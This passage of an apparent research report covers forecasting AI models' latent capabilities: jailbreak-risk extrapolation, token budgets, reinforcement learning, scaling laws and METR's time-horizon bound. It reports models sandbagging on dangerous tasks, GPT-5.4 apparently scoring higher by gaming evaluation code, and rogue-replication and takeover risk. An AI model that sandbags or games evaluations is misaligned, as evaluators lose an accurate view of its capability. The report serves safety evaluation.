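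Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the measured value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate can lead developers to think a model is safer than it is.

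To limit computation, most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any useful answer. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, whereas a real attacker would learn from failures and change tactics. The forecast therefore covers the gain from more attempts of the same kind, but not from a better method.

### Larger budgets

A model can also use extra computation to work longer on a single attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested six models on five benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual published limits.

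| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

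The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains there varied widely between models. Gains in software were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where such feedback is weak or absent.

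On its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a success grows with the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1. If, for illustration, a one-hour task takes 3 million tokens, a 40-hour task should take between 40 million and 120 million, and a limit of 10 million would make it look impossible for any model. AISI saw this happen with The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

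A forecaster can look at the end of the curve to see whether more gains are likely. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated networks at 100 million tokens, and expected further gains with more tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones after completing most of the steps, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off after far fewer. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has nearly finished the task or that it is stuck.

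The gain from a given method also changes from one generation of models to the next. Newer models gain more than older ones from large token budgets, as AISI's cyber tests showed. Splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but newer models gained less from it than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. A forecast based on gains measured in 2025 models would have underestimated the benefit of longer runs in 2026 and overestimated that of repeated attempts.

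### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Training is harder to forecast than sampling because it might give a model new abilities. Much of the recent debate is about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. If this training only makes existing abilities easier to reach, evaluators can estimate its results by sampling the model many times beforehand. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts might solve it reliably after training.

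Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found strong support for this view. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 problems that the base model rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

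Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, obtained much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without further training. They raise the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers to a power α, which favours the answers to which the model already gives the highest probability. With α = 4, an answer that starts at 40%, against two rivals at 30% each, rises to 61%. There are too many possible texts to calculate this directly, so their algorithm repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the more probable version. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of maths problems and beat it on a programming test outside the material used for reinforcement learning. It needs extra computation for each answer and access to the model's probabilities, which many customers of closed models lack.

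*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replies to Yue and colleagues. It accepts that pass@256 often falls during training but disputes what this means. Developers typically sample about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the chance of success on a single attempt, p, is around 1/8, and at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's training run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

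During training, the model began to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its level before training. An overall decline can therefore hide new successes, but the model may already have had a small chance of solving those problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

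*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at steps it can already do, which lets it complete combinations of steps that it could not complete before. This is one reason it is hard to tell a new ability from an improved one. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. No single step is new, but the ability to complete the task is effectively new for anyone who can make only a few attempts.

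Other results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small test in which an untrained model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19 of the same 20. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they did not test the prolonged-training recipes claimed to add abilities. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that one such recipe kept extending what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks but levelled off on others. It attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the original model already suited the task.

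Sampling a model before further training gives a useful preview of what it could do afterward, but doesn't set an upper limit. The preview is least reliable for tasks just beyond the model's reach, where a modest improvement in each step could produce a large change in performance. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's answers can add abilities that the original model lacked. An open model's latent capability can therefore grow when someone releases a better model for it to learn from.

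Much of this research used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from 2024, so it also provides evidence of gains on a fixed model after release. Karan and Du found a better way to sample from the model in October 2025, and Chen and colleagues reported a training method that improved its average pass@k in June 2026. Their baselines differ, so the results do not form a continuous history of the model's best score, but they show that outsiders were still finding improvements almost two years after its release.

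### The same model in different hands

Capability gains that researchers can obtain may not help other people. OpenAI's team retrained gpt-oss until it beat an expert baseline on written questions about biological threats. But in a trial of novices that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 5.2% of those with access to language models completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

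Completion was so rare in both groups that the difference of 1.4 points may well be due to chance, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also provides no evidence about later models. But it does not support assuming that a large gain on written questions means an equally large gain for a novice in a laboratory. Laboratory work requires practical skill, and a novice may not recognise which of a model's suggestions is right.

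Actors also differ in which gains they can afford. The verifier in Davidson and colleagues' survey made each answer 200 times as expensive. This hardly matters to someone who needs one answer, but a business that sells millions of answers could not afford it. A criminal who wants a single working exploit is closer to the person who needs one answer. Evaluators should therefore adjust a gain to reflect what the stated actor can afford and use before they add it to a test score.

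### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Choosing it can affect the forecast more than any later calculation. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's training multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 8, while METR's own improvements multiplied them by 1.4. If a new model scores 60% in its first test, a forecaster who expects a gain like the one from OpenAI's training would predict a best score of about 92%, a gap of 32 points. Expecting a gain like the one from METR's improvements would lead to a prediction of about 68%, a gap of 8 points.

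Forecasters should choose past cases that resemble the new one, most importantly in how well the first testers elicited the model. The next most important similarities are the kind of task, particularly whether a model or attacker can check the answer, and the actor's access, budget and time. Few cases will match on everything. Forecasters should also include cases in which extra effort achieved little, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity training of gpt-oss, because published papers mostly describe methods that worked.

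Once a forecaster has chosen a reference class, they need the spread of its gains as well as the average. Suppose the time horizons of five earlier models later rose by 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 3 doublings through better elicitation. The average gain is 1.2 doublings, and a forecast of the gain for one more model has a standard deviation of about 1.1. With σ_f = 1 and σ_ε = 0.5, as in the earlier horizon example, the new model's test gets a weight of 0.39. If the forecaster drops the model that gained 3 doublings as an outlier, the average falls to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3, and the weight on the test nearly doubles, to 0.74.

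Future gains may be smaller where developers have already built the old methods into training. Davidson and colleagues thought some methods, such as majority voting, might give only a one-time gain. They also expected larger models to benefit from methods that smaller ones could not use, and the results with larger token budgets support this.

A record of past gains includes only methods that people have already discovered. Before anyone knew about chain-of-thought prompting, a forecaster who averaged the gains from earlier prompts would have greatly underestimated the improvement for GPT-3. The outlier in the five-model example could be a similar discovery, and a forecaster who removes it assumes there won't be another before date t. That assumption is easier to defend for a three-month forecast than for a three-year one.

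## Predicting capability from scale and trend

The weighting formula also needs the forecast f and its standard deviation σ_f. Evaluators can estimate both from the model's training computation, its release date or its scores on other tests. If the measured score falls far below the forecast, they have reason to look for a fault in the test.

### From many benchmarks to one task

Training compute predicts performance well within a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in different sizes using the same recipe. Comparisons between families are harder because some developers get more capability from each unit of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by combining benchmark scores from many families, without training new models.

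They collected the scores of 77 base models (models with only pretraining) from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and other skills. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum was close to an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so it can be used as a general capability score, S. Two more sums, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

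Next, they related S to training computation, C. Within each family,

S = θ log C + ν

where θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns computation into capability. Computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in S within a family.

Finally, they mapped S to the score p on the task of interest with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(βS + α))

The values of α and β come from models that have already taken the test. Ruan and colleagues use all three sums, but one is enough to show the idea. In an invented example, S rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in computation, β is 1.5 and α is −1.

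| Training computation (arithmetic operations) | S | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | −1 | 8% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 27% |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 62% |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | 88% |

S grows by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 19, 35 and 26 points. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 46% for the third model, which scores 62%. An error in S changes the prediction most in the middle of the curve. An error of 0.3 shifts it by about 10 points at 62% and by about 5 at 88%.

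To check the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The predictions were accurate even on some tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. In May 2024 they also registered predictions for future models, and these held up on models released by that September, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks, but tested the method on only one or two held-out models per benchmark.

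The same approach can forecast an elicitation gain. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores on maths problems without chain-of-thought prompting and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves at a new model's S is its expected gain. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew much faster with capability than the gain from majority voting. An average of past gains would miss this growth, but fitting the curves requires other models' scores both with and without the method.

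A single general score may not be enough to predict a model's capabilities. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a capability scale from benchmark results for hundreds of models, but leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several, because different benchmarks cover different models. The scale correlates at 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Anthropic also uses a capability index to track its own models. Such an index is least reliable for a model that is unusually good or bad at one skill, and that skill could be a dangerous one.

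### The best score for a given amount of computation

A curve fitted to all models predicts a typical score, whereas latent capability concerns the best score models can reach. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models that developers had trained further after pretraining to estimate, for each amount of pretraining computation, the score that only 2% of models exceed. With 10²⁴ operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

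The boundary was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, the boundary kept rising as training methods improved.

A developer could use this boundary to estimate the overhang of a model that has only finished pretraining. Base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, so further training could improve them little there, but they were far below it on maths and instruction-following. The boundary includes only methods that someone has already tried. Zhang and colleagues also tested it just a few months ahead, within the range of computation they had seen, and a frontier model's training computation usually falls outside that range.

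Outsiders seldom know how much computation a developer used. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record of 62 AI systems and found no computation figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those released in 2026. Without access to the developer's records, outsiders need a different starting point for their forecasts.

### Six methods and a backtest

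A model's release date can also serve as a proxy for its capability, because newer frontier models benefit from both more computation and better algorithms. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts from release dates with forecasts from training computation. It uses each to predict benchmark scores, either directly or by first predicting a general capability score.

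The direct forecasts fit an S-shaped curve from date or computation to benchmark scores. METR's projections of time horizons also go straight from date to capability. The indirect forecasts first fit a straight line from date or computation to the general score, using only frontier models, and then an S-shaped curve from the general score to the benchmark, using all models. Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores, Ruan and colleagues' first component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. This gives six methods, two direct and four indirect.

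The backtest used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, divided by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
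|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date and the first component together gave the smallest error. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings for their main forecasts anyway, because nearly all public frontier models have one. The backtest contained few frontier models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 may therefore be due to chance, and errors on longer forecasts are probably larger.

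Pimpale and colleagues then tested 17 models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, using a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems this way, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made two forecasts, a low-elicitation one from their own runs and a high-elicitation one that added the best public results.

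| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | 90% reached, low elicitation | 90% reached, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The 33-point gap between 54% and 87% is a forecast of the overhang. A tester with the simple harness would report the lower score, while a team with the best available agent could get the higher one from frontier models of the same date. The forecast gap for Cybench was only 11 points, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to how little work had gone into Cybench agents. A small gap between two known methods can mean that people have put little effort into finding a better one.

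For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they had only METR's scores for eight models and made a single forecast. They expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How the SWE-bench forecasts turned out

The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. According to the SWE-bench project's news page, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python, had already reached 65% in July 2025. The project's "Bash Only" ranking, which runs every model in that harness, is the closest match to Pimpale and colleagues' set-up because the maintainers do not tune the harness for higher scores. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results of that month's run. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, came first with 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast, and nine other models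 scored at least 70%.

The high-elicitation forecast of 87% was slightly too high. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* gives Opus 4.5 a score of 80.9% and its main rivals 76.2% and 77.9%. According to R&D World, Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 82.0%, five points below the forecast, with extra computation for parallel attempts. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the aggregator There's AI For That, dates Anthropic's first score above 87%, which was 87.6%, to April 2026.

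The forecast was least accurate about the overhang. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple two-tool harness. Parallel attempts added about 5 points, whereas Pimpale and colleagues had expected better elicitation to add 33. Developers had apparently trained their models to do much of what elaborate harnesses used to do, as supporters of the narrowing-gap argument would expect. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, although the low-elicitation forecast had models reaching 90% in January 2028.

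However, "simple" no longer meant what it had in early 2025. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 up to 200,000 tokens for reasoning and a prompt that encouraged it to use tools more than 100 times, whereas the original harness stopped after 50 messages. Much of the computation had moved from the harness into the model's own reasoning, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for computation of this kind. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the paper, adds that some of its authors already considered the estimates too conservative.

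The choice of harness still mattered on other tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that, on a related benchmark, GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a plain command-line one, with gains ranging from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5.

Faults in the benchmark complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed" and cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. If correct solutions always failed on those problems, the highest possible score would be 90–95%, and 82.0% overall would mean 86–91% on the sound problems, which would make the high-elicitation forecast about right. A later score of 97.0% rules out a ceiling that low, so either correct solutions pass on many of the faulty problems, or models pass some of them without solving them properly. The later history of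 each project contains the human solution, so Epoch AI deletes it before a run. A harness that leaves it in place may expose the answer.

Errors that reject correct solutions lower actual scores, so they might fully explain why the high-elicitation forecast was five points too high, but they can't explain why the low-elicitation forecast was 23 points too low. Copied or memorised solutions could partly explain the low forecast, but the spread of reasoning models probably explains more, since it also made other forecasts inaccurate at about the same time.

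*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and extrapolates the frontier from models released before October 2024. Progress after that date was faster than extrapolated, and every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses language models as judges to compare two models' transcripts on tests that have become too easy and predict which model is more capable. Judges from before the reasoning era underestimated the maths ability of reasoning models released in early 2025.

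Averaging these methods would have helped little here, even though they use different evidence, because one change in training made them all err in the same direction. A forecaster should instead allow for such a break when setting σ_f. Suppose a forecast is usually wrong by about 8 points, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a break that adds another 25. The expected score then rises by 2.5 points and the standard deviation rises from 8 to 11. Most of the added uncertainty is on the high side, where a safety threshold would be.

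### Abilities that appear suddenly

An S-shaped curve is useful for forecasting only once some models score above chance, because scores at chance give almost no indication of when improvement will begin. Some sudden jumps occur because strict scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found jumps on two benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead.

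Their solution is to fine-tune the weak models on the task. With enough examples, a model that answers at random when prompted begins to succeed, and the more examples it gets, the weaker it can be. Snell and colleagues describe a model's general level by its pretraining loss ℓ, its average error in predicting text, which falls as models improve. They write the score as

score = A × max(E − ℓ, 0) + B

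so the score stays at the floor B until the loss drops below E, the point of emergence. With D training examples, that point is

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Researchers fit the curve to fine-tuned models and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. For instance, if α is 1 and the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 8,000 examples, 2.0 with 800 and 1.9 with 80, it should appear at 1.8 with eight. The next model to reach a loss of 1.8 should then have the ability without fine-tuning.

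Snell and colleagues tested this on four language benchmarks with the open OpenLLaMA models. Using saved states of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not yet acquired the abilities, they correctly predicted the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would acquire them. On two benchmarks, the predictions worked with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear, and on the other two with about half. If training computation grows fivefold a year, such predictions would give about ten months' warning on the first two benchmarks and five on the others.

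On a harder programming test, even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. The method predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

Snell and colleagues fine-tune a current model to reveal an overhang, then use the result to predict what a future model will do when prompted without fine-tuning. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. They warn that the method may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

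In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicts when a model will develop induction during a single training run. Induction is the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same text earlier. It depends on a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the appearance of that mechanism as an early warning. Across 30 runs that differed only in their random starting points, the warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

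Howe calibrated a 300-step interval on half of the runs, and it contained the true time when induction developed in all 15 remaining runs. The same rule, left unchanged, then succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. It gave no false alarms on runs that Howe had altered to prevent induction from developing.

The rule failed two further tests. The first used a language where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, and the precursor mechanism formed in all ten runs in which induction was impossible. This is the reverse of Barnett and Thiergart's worry that a dangerous ability might arrive without a precursor. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a change in the model's behaviour. In the second test, changing the learning rate or batch size more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A proportional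 rule, which puts the ability at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, then passed on all five new runs.

These models are much smaller than frontier models. The ones Howe trained have at most two layers, learn artificial languages and fit on one consumer graphics card. The largest that Snell and colleagues used to check a prediction has 13 billion parameters, against the 175 billion of GPT-3 in 2020. Skills such as copying a repeated sequence are also much simpler than breaking into a company network. Howe acknowledges that most dangerous abilities have no known precursor and that a frontier developer trains each model once, without the altered runs needed to measure false alarms. The work is useful mainly as a standard for scoring early warnings, which should include how much notice they give and how often they are wrong.

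### When a measured score falls short

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a new model will score 70% on a test of 200 tasks, with a standard error of 5 points, but the model scores 52%. Luck in the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap between the predicted and measured scores has a standard error of about 6 points (√(5² + 3.5²)). The shortfall of 18 points is nearly three times that. If the prediction and the test were both sound, a shortfall this large would occur about once in 600 comparisons.

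An error of five points is optimistic, though. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified scores to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 frontier models, the typical error was 8.2 points, the same as for the best method in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicts 87% on GPQA, with a 95% range from 71% to 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. With that typical error, an 18-point shortfall would occur by chance about once in 46 comparisons, so a developer who compares 50 results with their predictions should expect to see one.

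A model that scores below its predicted level may have no hidden capability, even when chance is an unlikely explanation. The prediction may be too high because the model is stronger in some fields than in others. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Anthropic's models scored 6.9 points lower on science than their coding results implied, and Google's scored 5.5 points higher. The prediction may also be too high if the training data contained answers to popular benchmarks, which would inflate the general score used to make it.

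A prediction and the result used to check it may come from different versions of a test. Costa compared seven models on METR's old and new task suites and found that a tenfold difference in time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about a sixteenfold difference on the new one, so adding a constant to the old results would not make them comparable.

Problems with the test itself may also lower a score. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. Broken tasks lower scores too. If 10% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a model that solves 70% of the rest will score 63% instead of 70%, which accounts for 7 of the 18 missing points. Refusals and formatting errors can account for more.

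Evaluators can start with the easiest checks by confirming the test version, reading the failed runs and seeing whether earlier models from the same developer fell short in the same way. They can then try a better harness or fine-tune the model. Comparing dangerous tasks with harmless ones in the same format also helps, because a faulty harness should lower scores on both, while refusals and sandbagging are more likely to affect only scores on the dangerous ones.

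The pattern of a model's failures can also suggest that it is holding back. Clymer, in a post for Redwood Research, points out that current models usually do worse on harder problems, so a model that fails easy ones and solves hard ones looks suspicious. A model that held back on only a few tasks would stand out, and one that held back on many would give training more chances to remove the behaviour. This check is weaker for unfamiliar skills, because nobody knows which problems the model should find easy.

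A shortfall is also weaker evidence when the trend is irregular, as Clymer cautions. Suppose the evaluators thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the test was weak, and that weak tests miss 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what they should conclude from the 18-point shortfall.

| Standard error of the prediction | Chance of so large a shortfall if the test is sound | Probability that the test is weak |
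|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 in 600 | 81% |
| 8.2 points | 1 in 46 | 36% |
| 15 points | 1 in 8 | 15% |

When a model scores below the forecast, a weak test is the most likely explanation if the trend is smooth, but the shortfall is only slight evidence of one if the trend is irregular. Evaluators should therefore set the forecast's standard error from past forecasts before they see the result, because afterwards they could easily choose one large enough to dismiss the shortfall.

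A test score that matches a forecast is weak evidence that the test captured a model's full capability if both share the same weakness, such as low elicitation. For example, a frontier model's score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would have exactly matched the low-elicitation forecast, even though Anthropic had reported 77.2% with a simple harness four months earlier.

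## Checking forecasts against what happened

The record of past forecasts is the best guide to σ_f, the standard deviation that determines how much weight a forecast gets relative to a test. Few capability forecasts have both a stated range and a known result. METR's November 2025 projection has both, and it helped to justify a finding of low risk. METR forecast an upper bound because it wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months, and an upper bound needs its own scoring method.

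### How to score an upper bound

A forecaster who states a 97.5th percentile gives the result a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding it. A fair score should account for how often results exceed that percentile, by how much, and how far ahead the forecaster set it.

A single success is weak evidence that a forecaster's confidence is justified. Suppose a forecaster claims 97.5% confidence in each upper bound, but results exceed the bounds 20% of the time. Any single bound still has an 80% chance of holding. At that failure rate, the chance of an unbroken run of successes falls below 5% only after 14 independent forecasts. At a 5% failure rate, it takes 59. A single failure is more informative, because it is eight times as likely from a forecaster whose bounds fail 20% of the time as from one whose bounds fail 2.5% of the time.

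A forecaster could also avoid every failure by setting absurdly high bounds. A score called the pinball loss discourages this. Let e = log₂(result / bound), the number of doublings by which the result exceeds the bound. For a 97.5th percentile,

penalty = 0.975 × e if e is positive, and 0.025 × |e| if it is negative

A forecaster gets the lowest average penalty over many forecasts by setting bounds that fail 2.5% of the time. If the time horizon turns out to be 6 hours, the penalties are as follows.

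| Upper bound | Did it hold? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 h | No | 0.26 |
| 13 h 25 min | Yes | 0.03 |
| 1,000 h | Yes | 0.18 |

The forecaster's lead time matters because an error in the growth rate accumulates. If horizons double every four months but a forecaster assumes seven, the forecast is too low by T × (1/4 − 1/7) doublings after T months. The error is about half a doubling after five months and 1.3 doublings after a year. A bound that held for five months therefore deserves less credit than an equally tight one that held for two years.

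Forecasters also need to settle the terms in advance, including whose models count, which version of the test applies and how to treat cheating. METR's projection applied only if there was no trend break, meaning a departure from the past rate of progress too large for the fitted trend to explain. Such a condition can make a forecast impossible to disprove, since any excess could be called a break. One remedy is to define a break by its causes, such as a stated jump in training computation. METR had already had a similar problem with its report on GPT-5, which covered further development only up to an improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that limiting a forecast by the size of the improvement was circular, and switched to a period of calendar time.

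### METR's projection for OpenAI

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two dangers. AI systems might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or they might acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans, which METR calls rogue replication. Either could happen before OpenAI released the model responsible, so METR's projection had to cover OpenAI's internal models as well as its public ones.

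METR resampled its test data many times. From each resample, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown. It moved the starting point back 60 days because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally before the release. It then projected the growth forward and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. For April 2026, that was 13 hours 25 minutes.

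This is about five times the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With the 60-day head start, the horizon would have to double about every three months to reach the bound from 2 hours 42 minutes, but only every five or six months from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the confidence interval. The bound therefore allowed for a serious underestimate of the current model's horizon or for unusually fast growth, but not for the extremes of both.

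METR thought most ways of doing this calculation would give a bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours in its argument about risk. METR chose the 60-day offset before OpenAI shared any information about it. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that METR thought justified the 20-hour figure, but outsiders cannot check this.

METR argued that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks like rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up would require automating almost all engineering, because in some areas reviewing code takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it. METR also treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on practical ability, because agents that could solve hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.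 It therefore concluded that the risk of AI takeover from OpenAI's on-trend models over the next six months was very low.

METR acknowledged that the trend might prove less informative than it hoped. METR had several years of data but had been making projections for only about eight months.

### What METR measured by April 2026

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The fourth column compares each horizon with the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes.

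| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Share of bound | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 44% | 66 min |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 h | 3.1–12.8 h | 42% | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 h | 3.9–11.6 h | 48% | 90 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 89% | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), April 2026 | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 130% | 3.1 h |

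The projection covered only OpenAI, whose two models in the table reached less than half the bound. METR also measured GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and its horizon must have been below 12 hours because METR still ranked Opus 4.6 first in late March. The bound therefore held for every OpenAI model that METR measured in the period. METR has not published a horizon for the next major release, GPT-5.5.

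The margin depends on how METR scored cheating. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's horizon rises to about 13 hours if successful cheating counts, which would put it just under the bound. The article is weak evidence because it is AI-generated and attributes the figure to an unnamed observer. But an increase of that size would fall between those METR reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

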